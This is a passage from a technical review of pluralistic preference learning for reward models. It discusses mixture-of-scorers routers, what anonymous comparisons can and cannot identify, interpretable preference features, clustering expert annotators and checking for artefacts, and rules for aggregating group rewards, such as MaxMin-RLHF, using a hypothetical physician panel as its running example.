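Without the balance term, eight of the nine settings tested collapsed onto one scorer. The last row of the table shows that a balance term can be too weak to prevent this. That row has the purest categories even though one scorer gets almost all the weight, because purity is calculated from each scorer's top 50 prompts, however little weight the scorer received on them. A developer should therefore check how evenly the weight is spread across scorers before interpreting the categories.

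The router in this model takes only the prompt as input, so it groups questions. On another preference dataset, Wang and colleagues trained 20 scorers and had a language model describe the prompts each one handled. The descriptions include competitive mathematics problems, requests for summaries and requests for legal advice. Grouping by question would suit the physician whose standards depend on the case. But when six physicians disagree with two others about the same blood-pressure question, the router uses the same weights for all eight.

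If the developer does know who made some of the choices, they can freeze the scorers and retrain only the router for one person. Wang and colleagues did this with sets of 50 comparisons, each favouring one quality such as humour or scientific rigour. Average accuracy rose by 25.8 points to 72.1%, while the version without the added terms gained 9.6 points to reach 53.5%. The advantage was much smaller when both versions had learned from Arena votes, at 79.2% against 78.7%. On PersonalLLM, a dataset of individual users' preferences, retraining the router added only 2.5 points, though the version without the added terms lost accuracy.

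Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, apply the same idea to robots, explicitly to cope with annotators who disagree. Their router looks at the robot's whole movement instead of a prompt and blends four scorers. To prevent collapse, they add a penalty

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big(\bar g_k - \tfrac{1}{K}\Big)^2$$

where ḡ_k is the average weight of scorer k over a batch and K is the number of scorers. With four scorers, the penalty is 0 when they share the work equally and 0.75 when one does everything. Trained on human preference labels, PrefMoE had the highest average performance in all three groups of tasks, although no method won on every task.

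PrefMoE still gives each movement one reward, so it predicts the same probability for every annotator who compares the same two movements. It can learn that smoothness matters more in some movements than in others, but it can't represent one annotator who values smoothness and another who values speed. Extra scorers also make the model more flexible, which could improve its predictions even if all the annotators agreed.

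### What anonymous comparisons leave open

A better router would not solve this problem if the data contain only one anonymous comparison per person. Suppose many physicians each compare the short and the long blood-pressure answer once, and 70% choose the short one. If there are two preference types, with a share π of the physicians in the first, then

$$\pi a + (1-\pi)\,b = 0.70$$

where a and b are the probabilities that a physician of each type picks the short answer. This is one equation with three unknowns, and very different panels satisfy it:

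| Panel | How the 70% arises |
|---|---|
| One undecided type | Everyone picks the short answer 70% of the time |
| Two opposed types | 75% of physicians pick it 90% of the time, and 25% pick it 10% of the time |
| One firm type and one with a mild opposite preference | Half always pick it, and half pick it 40% of the time |
| Hidden ties | 40% always pick it, and 60% see no difference and toss a coin |

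Asking more physicians would make the 70% more precise, but it wouldn't help choose between the rows. A second pair of answers would add another equation but also two more unknowns, because each type has its own probability of choosing a given answer. Assumptions about how preferences on different questions are related can narrow the possibilities, but the result then depends partly on those assumptions.

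Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly what such data leave open. They describe a question by three numbers. The first, μ, is the average lean: the share choosing the short answer minus the share choosing the long one, or 0.4 here. The second, τ, is the variance of the lean between people, which measures persistent disagreement. The third, α, is the share of responses that would be a tie or a refusal if the form allowed it. Forced anonymous choices determine μ and nothing else, as long as the vote isn't unanimous. Every combination of α and τ that satisfies

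$$0 \le \alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

produces the same data. With μ at 0.4, ties could account for anything from none to 60% of the responses, and τ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.84.

Asking the same physicians twice determines τ. If Y is +1 for the short answer and −1 for the long one, then

$$\tau = \text{average of } Y_1Y_2 \;-\; (\text{average of } Y)^2$$

where Y₁ and Y₂ are one physician's two choices. In the panel with two opposed types, physicians repeat their own choice 82% of the time, so the average product is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64 and τ is 0.64 − 0.16 = 0.48. In the undecided panel, they repeat it only 58% of the time, and τ is 0. A "no preference" button determines α, and the developer needs both to find all three numbers. If physicians remember their first answers and repeat them, τ will look larger than it is.

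A small panel will struggle to supply enough data. Saravanan and colleagues give sample sizes that guarantee the right decision about whether to treat disagreement as noise, personalise or ask for more information. If τ and α are both at least 0.2 from the thresholds for that decision, their formula requires about 3,800 repeated pairs and 15,000 ordinary comparisons on a single question for 95% confidence. These are worst-case figures. Their simulations used well-separated cases, with 512 ordinary comparisons and at most 64 of each richer kind per question. Eight physicians can supply only eight repeated pairs per question unless the developer asks them the same question again, so the developer would have to combine many questions and assume that the physicians divide in the same way on all of them. Even a precise estimate of τ doesn't show who belongs to which type or whether the disagreement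 comes from a lasting misunderstanding.

Rankings of three outputs can also provide information that separate comparisons lack. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Chidambaram and colleagues argue for collecting three-way or otherwise richer feedback because two-way choices can be insufficient when subgroups have different preferences. Suppose the developer adds an answer of medium length. In one panel, half the physicians rank the answers short, medium, long, and the other half rank them in reverse. In another panel, half rank them medium, short, long, and the other half rank those in reverse. Every pair of answers splits both panels evenly, so anonymous comparisons look identical. The rankings show that nobody in the first panel puts the medium answer last, but half the physicians in the second panel do, so the developer could use it as a compromise only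 in the first panel. Even with rankings, if all six possible orders are equally common, the developer can't tell whether the panel contains six firm groups or one group that can't decide.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no method can learn the average of people's rewards from anonymous comparisons. The comparisons don't even determine which answer has the higher average reward. If every physician on a panel picks the short answer 70% of the time, its average reward is 0.85 higher than the long answer's. But the same 70% could come from a panel in which four fifths of physicians pick the short answer 87.5% of the time and the rest pick it once in ten thousand times. The short answer's reward is then 1.9 higher for the first group and 9.2 lower for the second, so its average is 0.3 lower than the long answer's.

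### Criteria that people can read

Comparisons can still show which properties the chosen answers tend to have. If a method describes these properties in plain language, the developer can ask the physicians whether the descriptions match what they care about.

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) extract such properties without deciding in advance what to look for. They convert both responses in a comparison into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild its input from a few active features, then learns 32 features of these differences, about four of which are active for any comparison. A language model is given five pairs with a high value for a feature and writes a short description of it, such as "uses emojis". Finally, a logistic regression estimates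 how much each feature affects which response people choose, with response length held constant.

Averaged across seven datasets, the features improved on guessing by about two thirds as much as a full reward model did. They also revealed some preferences that developers might not want to train on. Arena users were 31 percentage points less likely to choose a response that refused their request, often when refusing was the safe response. Jokes made a response more likely to be chosen on Reddit but less likely in HH-RLHF, a dataset collected by Anthropic researchers, so a developer who mixes such datasets trains on opposite preferences.

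Movva and colleagues checked the descriptions in three ways. First, another language model judged new pairs using only a feature's description, and they kept the feature only if these judgements correlated significantly with its values. Second, they compared the features with reasons that annotators had written for 5,000 choices. At least one of the four active features matched the written reason 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random. This high baseline suggests that many descriptions are broad enough to fit unrelated reasons. Third, three outside researchers rated 47 predictive features and found all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful.

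An accurate description can also give the wrong idea of what people want. In one dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of being preferred by 34 points. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that people mostly disliked the topic because it was irrelevant to their question. If physicians often reject answers that mention side effects, the developer should check whether the side effects were relevant before concluding that physicians don't want to hear about them.

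When the data identified the annotators, the same features could also describe how they differ. Most annotators preferred lists to paragraphs, but the fitted model estimated that 18% preferred paragraphs, and no other feature divided annotators as much. Giving each annotator their own weight on this one feature improved predictions by about 1% after 16 conversations. The gain is small, but annotators can also read the description of their preference and confirm or reject it.

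Two limits matter for physicians. First, a dataset can only reveal preferences about properties that differ within its pairs. If both answers always state their uncertainty, or neither does, no method will find the two physicians who value such statements. Second, Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. For example, an embedding might reflect an answer's formal tone but not the fact that its dose is wrong.

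Other feature methods have been checked less thoroughly. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses GPT-4o to name a reward model's internal features from the texts that activate them. Wang and colleagues tested how well descriptions predicted where a feature or scorer was active, and found a correlation of 0.09 for this method, 0.21 for the method by Movva and colleagues and 0.38 for their own. Their own method describes prompts rather than differences between responses, which may make its descriptions easier to match.

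### Principles extracted from choices

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) use written principles instead of features. A language model proposes principles that could explain each comparison, such as choosing the more polite response. Many of these principles are nearly the same, so the method groups them by their embeddings and keeps one from each group. It then tests how well each remaining principle reproduces the recorded choices, discards those that don't help or rarely apply, and returns a short list, which the researchers call a constitution. The clusters contain principles, so one person's choices can contribute to several clusters.

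The main check is whether a language model that follows the constitution makes the same choices as the annotators. Agreement is weak evidence if the model would have made those choices anyway, so Findeis and colleagues also reversed every choice in a dataset of general preferences. GPT-4o extracted principles from 65 reversed comparisons and then judged 65 new ones. It agreed with 66% of the new reversed choices with the principles and 27% without them. The method can therefore learn preferences that the language model doesn't already share, though it still got about a third of the new choices wrong.

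They also applied the method to two demographic groups in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics. The principles suggested that one group wanted conciseness and the other often wanted more detail. But they had selected the first group's 30 comparisons because people in that group had preferred the model Mistral-7b, so its principles may describe how that model writes as much as what the group wants. They had too few comparisons to test either group's principles on new choices.

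In another experiment, Findeis and colleagues wrote constitutions for two individual users, from 9 comparisons for one and 12 for the other, again with no new choices to test them on. With so few comparisons, chance could well explain a good fit. Out of 100 principles unrelated to a person's choices, about two would still match at least eight of nine choices and look convincing. The researchers themselves warn that several constitutions may fit the same data equally well, and that a principle can predict people's choices without being the reason for them.

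### Grouping the experts' own reasons

Developers can ask physicians to write down why they chose an answer. These reasons are easy to embed and cluster, but the clusters may reflect the cases rather than the physicians' preferences, because two physicians' reasons about blood pressure will usually have more similar embeddings than one physician's reasons about blood pressure and diabetes.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, measured this effect with four annotators who explained their judgements on two language tasks, one of which was deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On that task, they trained a classifier to guess who had written an explanation, where random guessing would be right 25% of the time. From an embedding of the item, the label and the explanation together, it was right 41.9% of the time. They then embedded the item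 separately and removed its direction from the embedding of the label and explanation:

$$e' = e - (e \cdot q)\,q$$

Here q is the embedding of the item and e is the embedding of the label and explanation. Both are scaled to length 1, as is the result, e′. Using e′ raised the classifier's accuracy to 56.5%. Averaging 50 of an annotator's explanations raised it to 96.4%, because the content of individual items tends to cancel out while the annotator's habits remain.

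The habits may reflect writing style rather than preferences, however. A classifier that used only surface features such as length and negation was right 50.2% of the time, well above the 41.9% from the unprocessed embeddings. Clustering physicians' reasons could therefore separate those who write long notes from those who write short ones. A developer could have a language model restate each reason as a bare criterion before embedding it, which should remove some of the style. Averaging also requires dozens of reasons from each physician and a record of who wrote them, so it doesn't help with anonymous data.

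Chen and colleagues also trained language models to imitate each annotator. For the sentence task, they paired different annotators' explanations for the same label and trained the model to prefer the target annotator's version. This made the imitations more recognisable, which shows that people who reach the same judgement can still differ consistently in how they explain it.

### Same choice, different reasons

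Suppose two physicians, Adler and Brandt, each compare 20 pairs of answers. In every pair, the short answer recommends tablets and the long one offers alternatives. Both physicians pick the short answer 18 times. Adler writes that patients will read it to the end, and Brandt writes that it gets the patient on treatment. Clustering their choices puts them in the same group, while clustering their written reasons separates them.

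The grouping that better predicts their next choice depends on what they are comparing. If the comparison resembles the first 20, both groupings predict the short answer with 90% probability, and the shared reward model has twice as much data. But suppose the short answer now advises waiting six months, and the long one recommends starting tablets today. The earlier choices can't show whether length or treatment mattered, because the two always went together. A model that gives them equal weight predicts a 50% chance for each answer. If the written reasons are right, Adler picks the short answer and Brandt the long one, each 90% of the time.

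If one comparison in ten is of this new kind, grouping by choices predicts 86% of their choices correctly and grouping by reasons predicts 90%. This four-point advantage is small, and splitting 40 comparisons between two reward models could easily cancel it out. The advantage grows if a policy starts writing answers that combine length and treatment in new ways, which may well happen during training.

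All this depends on physicians' reasons describing how they choose. If Brandt chooses by length and thinks of treatment afterwards, a model based on his stated reason will be right only 10% of the time on the new comparisons. On those comparisons, grouping by reasons does better only if the stated reasons are right more than half the time. Lin and colleagues found that experts' stated criteria didn't fully capture their judgements, so physicians' reasons may be wrong too, but that finding doesn't show how often.

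The developer can find out by showing both physicians the new pair. This is a discriminating comparison, meaning that two preference types would choose differently on it. If Brandt picks the long answer, his choice favours his stated reason over length by nine to one. If he does so on two such pairs, the ratio is 81 to one. Another 20 comparisons like the first ones would not favour either explanation.

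## Telling a real preference type from an artefact

A clustering algorithm asked for two groups returns two, whether or not the experts fall into groups. Suppose eight physicians have the same preferences, and each has a 70% chance of picking the short answer. Over ten choices each, chance alone would typically lead them to pick it 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9 times. The best split puts the three highest counts in one cluster and the other five in another, raising the clustering objective from −48.9 to −46.7. The developer would see a minority of three who especially favour short answers, even though the difference arose by chance.

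A real preference type should fit more than the choices that produced it. Its reward model should predict its members' judgements on new cases better than the pooled model does. The same experts should end up together when the developer repeats the clustering on a different sample of cases. The type should also fit some experts who weren't on the panel, because otherwise it describes only two or three people.

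### How many labels it takes to place an expert

The easiest case is one in which the developer already knows both types and only has to place a new physician. Only discriminating comparisons help with this. Suppose she follows her type on 70% of them. The best guess is the type that matches most of her choices, and with an odd number n of discriminating comparisons this guess is wrong with probability

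$$\sum_{k=0}^{(n-1)/2} \binom{n}{k}\, 0.7^k\, 0.3^{\,n-k}$$

The last column of the table assumes that one comparison in five discriminates.

| Discriminating comparisons | Chance of misplacing one physician | Chance of placing all eight correctly | Labels per physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 24% | 25 |
| 15 | 5% | 66% | 75 |
| 35 | 0.6% | 95% | 175 |

A physician who follows her type 90% of the time is much easier to place, and three discriminating comparisons bring the error below 3%.

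One in five is a plausible guess. In one dataset of open-ended user requests, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators disagreed on 24% of comparisons, leaving out those where nobody had more than a slight preference. Some of that disagreement must be noise, so the share of comparisons on which two particular types differ could well be lower.

Few datasets offer 75 labels per person. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes an unusually large one, with 3,603 annotators in five countries and a median of 67 comparisons each. If one in five comparisons distinguishes the types, the median annotator has about 13 distinguishing comparisons. That is enough to assign that person to the right type 94% of the time, provided the types are already known. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) set aside half of each user's PRISM data for testing, which left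 fewer than four training examples per person. At the same one-in-five rate, most of those users would have one distinguishing comparison or none.

Learning the types while assigning physicians to them takes more labels, because the developer doesn't know which comparisons discriminate between types. Suppose two physicians have labelled the same 75 comparisons, 15 of which discriminate. On those 15, they agree 58% of the time if they share a type and 42% if they don't, a difference of 2.4 comparisons on average. If each picks the generally better answer 90% of the time on the other 60, chance moves their total number of agreements by about 3.5 either way, which is more than the difference the developer is looking for. If the types were already known, the same 75 labels would place either physician with 95% accuracy.

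Pooling evidence across the panel helps, but a type with two members is still defined by only two people's choices. Kim and colleagues say that modelling each user first and then clustering the models becomes unreliable when labels are few, because every error in an individual model carries over into the grouping. They therefore learn groups and rewards together.

### Choosing the number of clusters

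Held-out likelihood is the most direct guide. The developer sets some cases aside, fits one, two and three clusters to the rest, and chooses the number that makes the held-out choices most probable. For the eight like-minded physicians, two clusters would have a log-likelihood of about −51.2 on ten new choices each, worse than the pooled model's −48.9. For the panel of six and two whose members follow their types 90% of the time, two clusters would have a log-likelihood of about −26.0 on new choices too.

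Weaker types are harder to detect. Suppose the six physicians and the two follow their types only 70% of the time, and one comparison in five distinguishes the types. With 25 held-out comparisons per physician, the true types then have an expected advantage of 2.5 over the pooled model, but that advantage varies by about 2.1 either way by chance. The pooled model would therefore score higher roughly one time in eight, even if the developer had estimated both types perfectly.

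Held-out cases also test the clusters only on the eight physicians whose comparisons formed them. To test the clusters on someone new, the developer can leave out one physician, cluster the other seven, assign her to a cluster using half of her comparisons, and predict the other half. But if she is one of the two dissenters, the minority's reward model is then trained on only one physician's comparisons.

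More comparisons from the same eight people can't make up for this. *Who and What?* (2026) shows why with POPQUORN, a dataset of ratings by annotators whose demographics are known. Differences by race, age and gender looked highly significant in a model that ignored who gave each rating, but not in one that allowed each annotator their own average. The estimated difference for Hispanic or Latino annotators hardly changed, from −0.41 to −0.40, but its standard error rose from 0.08 to 0.28. The first model had counted many ratings by one person as if they came from many people. A developer who treats 200 comparisons by two physicians as 200 pieces of evidence about a type makes the same mistake.

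The developer can also check whether the clusters are stable by repeatedly sampling the cases with replacement, clustering the physicians again each time, and recording how often each pair lands in the same cluster. Resampling the physicians is less useful with such a small panel. When eight are drawn at random with replacement, both dissenters appear in only 41% of draws, and neither appears in 10%. Unstable clusters do not prove that a disagreement is an artefact. If a panel divides on both length and language, sorting it into two clusters may separate the physicians by length in one sample and by language in the next, even though both disagreements are real.

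Shuffling annotators' identities shows how much apparent structure can arise by chance. For each case, the developer keeps the eight choices but randomly reassigns who made them, then clusters again. Shuffling the panel of six and two would reduce the gain from a second cluster from 22.9 to about 2. Chen and colleagues ran this kind of test with 5,000 shuffles on their four annotators' written explanations. The annotators differed substantially more in features such as length and negation than they did after shuffling. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* reports no such test for its two groups of summary workers.

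This test works with eight experts because its statistical power depends mainly on the number of comparisons. But it shows only that the experts differ consistently, so eight physicians with eight different outlooks would pass it, as Chen and colleagues' four annotators did. To decide whether a third cluster is justified, the developer should shuffle only within the two clusters already found, since a full shuffle also removes the difference between those two. If a cluster has only two physicians, though, shuffling within it leaves very little to compare.

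### Clusters that imitate preference types

A cluster can pass all these checks and still not be a preference type, because other differences between experts are just as persistent as differences in preference.

Specialty is the most likely source of false types in an expert panel, because developers send cardiology questions to cardiologists. Suppose all eight physicians prefer short answers to blood pressure questions and full lists of options for cancer treatment. If four judge only blood pressure answers and the other four judge only cancer answers, clustering can separate the two groups perfectly. The clusters will predict preferences on new cases in each specialty, reappear in every resample and fit the next cardiologist who joins, even though all eight physicians have the same preferences.

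A developer can check for this by having everyone judge a common set of cases. On those cases the eight physicians would choose alike, and the clusters would disappear. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) points out that PRISM was collected in a way that prevents overlap between users and prompts, so it can't be used for this check. Some clustering methods can run without shared cases, but a developer still couldn't tell whether the people differ or only their questions do. Shuffling identities within a case also requires several people to have judged it.

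Having every physician label a common set reduces the number of different comparisons the panel can cover. If each of the eight physicians makes 100 comparisons and 75 are common to all, their 800 labels cover only 275 different comparisons. A pilot can make the common set smaller by finding comparisons that divide opinion. If half of the comparisons in the set do so, a set of 30 contains the fifteen needed. The developer should then test the clusters on comparisons that the pilot didn't select, because choosing those on which these physicians happened to differ guarantees some division. The cases should also come from areas of medicine that all eight practise, or the common set will measure knowledge of the subject rather than preference.

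**Length and format** can hide what the experts disagree about. Adler and Brandt, for example, chose the same short answers for different reasons. The developer can write pairs of answers that give the same advice at two lengths, and pairs that give different advice at the same length. If the clusters differ only on the first kind, they disagree about presentation, and a setting for answer length might serve both groups without a second reward model.

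Numerical scores partly reflect how each person uses the scale. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgement, found that annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) from 10% to 81%. Clustering such scores would probably separate strict annotators from lenient ones. Comparisons avoid most of this problem, but annotators still varied in how often they chose the option labelled A (53% to 70%) and how often they declared ties (0% to 26%). Showing the answers in random order keeps a habit of choosing the first one from looking like a preference.

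**Unequal competence** produces clusters when several experts share a gap in knowledge or answer carelessly. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of methods for annotator disagreement, traces the usual way of handling this to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 estimated the correct labels and each annotator's error rates together. The survey also covers NUTMEG, a newer method that estimates competence within demographic groups and predicts labels for each group, so it need not treat a group's disagreement as error. The simplest safeguard for a panel is to include comparisons with a settled answer in the common set and to repeat some of the contested ones.

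The repeats matter because careless ratings can be biased in one direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two prompts with the same meaning but different wording, the ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases. The less consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, so a clustering algorithm could present them as a permissive type. Part of this pattern may be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, a developer should check whether each member of a cluster rates consistently before inferring what the members value.

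Artefacts caused by **instructions and dates** are harder to detect because consistency checks don't reveal them. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean actionable, and each may apply that reading consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing people about how they interpret the criteria, or using differential item functioning analysis, which looks for questions that two groups answer differently even though they match on the quality being measured. Written instructions also vary between projects. The annotators in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* were told to follow their own preferences, values and interests, while many projects ask for judgements against a fixed standard. If data from both kinds of project are combined, the clusters may only reflect which project the annotators worked on.

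To prevent this, the developer should give everyone the same instructions and spread each physician's cases over the whole collection period. If four physicians work in March and four in September, a new treatment guideline published in June could make the two groups' preferences differ. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that repeating some questions at the end can reveal whether individuals have changed their minds.

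### Types or a continuum

Even when experts' priorities really differ, the experts may vary by degree, with most of them somewhere in the middle, rather than fall into types.

The best evidence for types among real annotators comes from *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025). A language model read some of a rater's judgements and wrote a short description of the values behind them. A second model used the description to predict the rater's other judgements. The researchers then looked for a small set of descriptions that could represent all the raters. They formed the clusters on half of the raters and tested them on the other half. They assigned each new rater to a cluster using some of that rater's judgements, then predicted the rest. A panel of eight is hardly large enough for this kind of test.

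Sorensen and colleagues measured how much the prediction loss fell when the model was given a rater's cluster, as a share of the fall when it was given that rater's own examples. With two clusters, this share was 60% on DICES, a dataset of toxicity judgements by 160 people, and 51% on a US opinion survey. With eight clusters, predictions were about as good as with a separate description for each rater. They suggest that most raters in these datasets may fall into very few "modes". Clusters were less useful on a hate-speech dataset and on ValuePrism, a collection of moral judgements. They acknowledge that they can't fully tell whether the method missed the groups there or the variation is hard to group.

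These results fit a continuum of preferences just as well as distinct types. If people's preferences follow a bell curve, splitting it in the middle and describing everyone by the average of their half captures 2/π, or 64%, of the variation. Eight well-chosen groups capture about 97%. The comparison is rough because prediction loss isn't the same as variation, but getting 60% from two clusters isn't evidence of a gap between them. The DICES descriptions also suggest that the clusters differ in degree, since one has a high tolerance for offensive language and the other is sensitive to potential harm.

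The difference between datasets is also hard to interpret. Clustering worked best on the two datasets in which every rater had judged the same items, which may explain part of the difference. In ValuePrism, the researchers treated each of about 4,500 values, rights and duties as a separate rater, so its results aren't evidence about people.

Other researchers assume that preferences vary continuously. *LoRe* gives each person their own weights on a few shared reward functions, which Bose and colleagues argue avoids rigid categories. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) collected clinicians' judgements on mental-health questions and treats most variation between clinicians as legitimate. It gives each clinician an offset and a slope for how strict or inclusive they are. Of the studies in this dispute, it comes closest to an expert panel, but its continuous scale is a modelling choice, so it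 doesn't show that expert preferences are continuous.

Tests on real annotators haven't settled which approach predicts better. The table shows accuracy for people whose data wasn't used to train the shared model. PAL represents each person as a blend of prototypes. The later tests come from *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which used the same two datasets.

| Model | PRISM, Bose and colleagues | PRISM, later test | Reddit summaries, Bose and colleagues | Reddit summaries, later test |
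|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 61.0% | 64.2% | 60.0% | 67.8% |
| PAL | 59.0% | 61.4% | 64.9% | 65.9% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 63.1% | 66.2% | 68.6% |

In the original tests, LoRe beat the pooled model by ten points on PRISM and six on the summaries. In the later tests, LoRe fell slightly behind on PRISM and was less than one point ahead on the summaries, where the pooled model had improved by almost eight points. The gain from personalisation therefore depends heavily on how good the pooled baseline is. The method in *One Adapts to Any* learns a common starting point for everyone's weights. It beat the pooled model by 0.7 and 1.2 points when it used the same underlying reward model.

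PAL's results also show why a developer should test on new users. In Bose and colleagues' experiment, PAL was right 70.8% of the time for PRISM users it had trained on and 59.0% of the time for new users. The second figure was below the pooled model's. The later test found almost no such gap (61.7% and 61.4%). But PAL's weaker results aren't evidence against types, because both PAL and LoRe allow any blend instead of assigning each user to one type. A clean test would compare hard clusters with individual weights on the same features.

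Individual weights have an advantage over clusters because they can represent types if types exist, while clusters can only approximate a continuum. Bose and colleagues simulated users who each followed one of ten reward models almost exactly. From nine comparisons per new user, LoRe, which uses individual weights, predicted 93.3% of choices correctly, against 86.4% for the pooled model.

Repeated judgements don't show whether the types are real either. Saravanan and colleagues measure persistent disagreement as a variance, which can be the same for two opposed camps as for a smooth spread. The developer has to look at how the individual weights are distributed, and eight experts are too few for that. If eight physicians' preferences were drawn at random from an even spread, the widest gap between neighbours would cover at least a third of the distance between the two extremes 59% of the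 time, even with no measurement error. With 40 physicians, a gap that wide would occur less than once in 100,000 panels.

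## Training one system when the groups want different things

Suppose the developer has confirmed that the group of six physicians and the group of two have different priorities, and has fitted a reward model to each group. The system still has to give the 58-year-old man an answer about his blood pressure. The developer can train a separate policy on each reward, choose between the rewards based on the user or the case, or combine the rewards into one and train a single policy on it.

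### A policy for each group

Park and colleagues train one policy per cluster, because fine-tuning a language model for every person may be impractical. If each physician's practice uses its own group's policy, patients of the six physicians in one group get short answers and patients of the two in the other get long ones, so nobody has to weigh one group's reward against the other's. But a patient who uses the system without seeing one of these physicians belongs to neither group, so the developer needs another way to choose a policy for them.

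A system can choose how to answer based on the type of case when all eight physicians agree on what each type needs. For example, it can give every blood-pressure patient a short answer and every cancer patient a full list of options. This doesn't work when the physicians disagree about the same blood-pressure question.

The system could also let the patient decide, by asking whether he wants a recommendation or a comparison of the options and then using the matching policy. The two dissenters prefer long answers because they think patients should choose for themselves, so a system that lets the patient choose has already adopted their principle and isn't neutral. Some of the six might object that a worried patient will ask for every option and then do nothing.

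### Combining the rewards

If all patients are to get the same kind of answer, the developer needs a rule for combining the groups' rewards. The table adds two intermediate answers to the original short and long ones. Each group's least preferred answer has a reward of 0, and the rewards for the short and long answers still differ by 2.2 in both groups.

| Answer | The six | The two | Average | Average weighted by size | Minimum |
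|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2.2 | 0 | 1.10 | **1.65** | 0 |
| Short, with a sentence on alternatives | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | **1.5** |
| Long, ending with a recommendation | 1.0 | 2.1 | **1.55** | 1.28 | 1.0 |
| Long | 0 | 2.2 | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0 |

Each rule picks a different answer. The plain average counts each group equally and gives every patient the long answer with a recommendation. Weighting by size gives everyone the short answer. The minimum gives everyone the short answer with a sentence on alternatives, which neither group ranks first.

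Park and colleagues describe a family of rules that covers the range between the average and the minimum. For N people with rewards r_i,

$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} e^{\alpha r_i}\Big)$$

As α approaches 0, this becomes the average, and as α falls towards minus infinity, it becomes the minimum. The sum runs over people, so the average is weighted by group size. With α at −1, the four answers score 1.10, 1.50, 1.18 and 0.25, so the compromise already scores higher than the short answer. Feedback cannot determine α, which expresses how much the developer cares about whoever is worst off. Liu and colleagues also leave open whether the goal should be an average, a subgroup's reward, a personal one or a robust aggregate.

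### What MaxMin-RLHF achieved

MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, maximises the minimum. They motivate it with their lower bound on how far a pooled reward must be from a group's own. The policy π should maximise

$$\min_u \; \text{average of } r_u(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \text{starting model})$$

At each step, the method calculates every group's average reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise the lowest average. Because the method compares averages over all the policy's answers, the policy can also satisfy both groups by varying its answers. If the compromise in the table were worth only 1.0 to each group, the best policy (ignoring the penalty) would give a random third of patients the short answer and the rest the long answer with a recommendation, for an average of 1.4 in each group. Physicians might reasonably dislike a system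 that chooses at random which patients hear about their options.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method in their film-review experiment, where short, positive reviews could satisfy both groups. The MaxMin policy wrote such reviews, unlike the policy trained on a pooled reward.

They then used Tulu2 and the three pairs of simulated user groups from their clustering test. Each policy answered 50 test prompts, and GPT-4 used each group's preferences to judge whether the policy's answers were better than the original Tulu2's. The table shows the win rates. Group A is the larger group wherever the sizes differ.

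| Training | Pair 1, A | Pair 1, B | Pair 2, A | Pair 2, B | Pair 3, A | Pair 3, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 57.5% | 60.0% | 54.5% | 56.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| Pooled, 1:1 | 56.0% | 52.0% | 53.7% | 54.0% | 55.9% | 52.6% |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 57.8% | 44.0% | 55.6% | 51.7% | 55.6% | 48.9% |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 54.8% | 48.0% | 52.1% | 49.4% | 58.1% | 46.7% |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 55.1% | 45.1% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% | 45.0% |

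Compared with the 10:1 policy, MaxMin raised the smaller group's win rate by 10 to 15 points. The larger group's win rate was only 0.3 to 1.1 points below the best pooled policy for each pair. It was also higher than under the 10:1 policy, which is odd because that policy learned almost entirely from the larger group's choices. With 50 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about seven points, so the experiment can't show whether the larger group loses nothing or several points.

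The comparison also gives MaxMin an advantage, because Chakraborty and colleagues seem to have learned its two rewards from equal numbers of users, while three of the four pooled policies used skewed data. Against the pooled policy with equal groups, MaxMin's gains for group B shrink to 8.0, 2.0 and 2.9 points. When Mukherjee and colleagues tested MaxMin on film reviews, the minority came close to parity only once it supplied about 20% of the data.

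The minimum also ignores cluster size. A cluster of two people has as much influence as a cluster of six, even if the two were just careless. An average weighted by size would limit a false cluster's influence to its share of the panel.

### Rewards without a common scale

All these rules assume that a reward of 1.5 means as much to one group as to the other. The comparisons don't support this assumption, because they don't determine each group's zero point. Adding 3 to all of the six physicians' rewards raises every average by the same amount, so averaging still selects the same answers. But the lowest reward for each answer then always comes from the two dissenters, so the minimum rule gives every patient the long answer.

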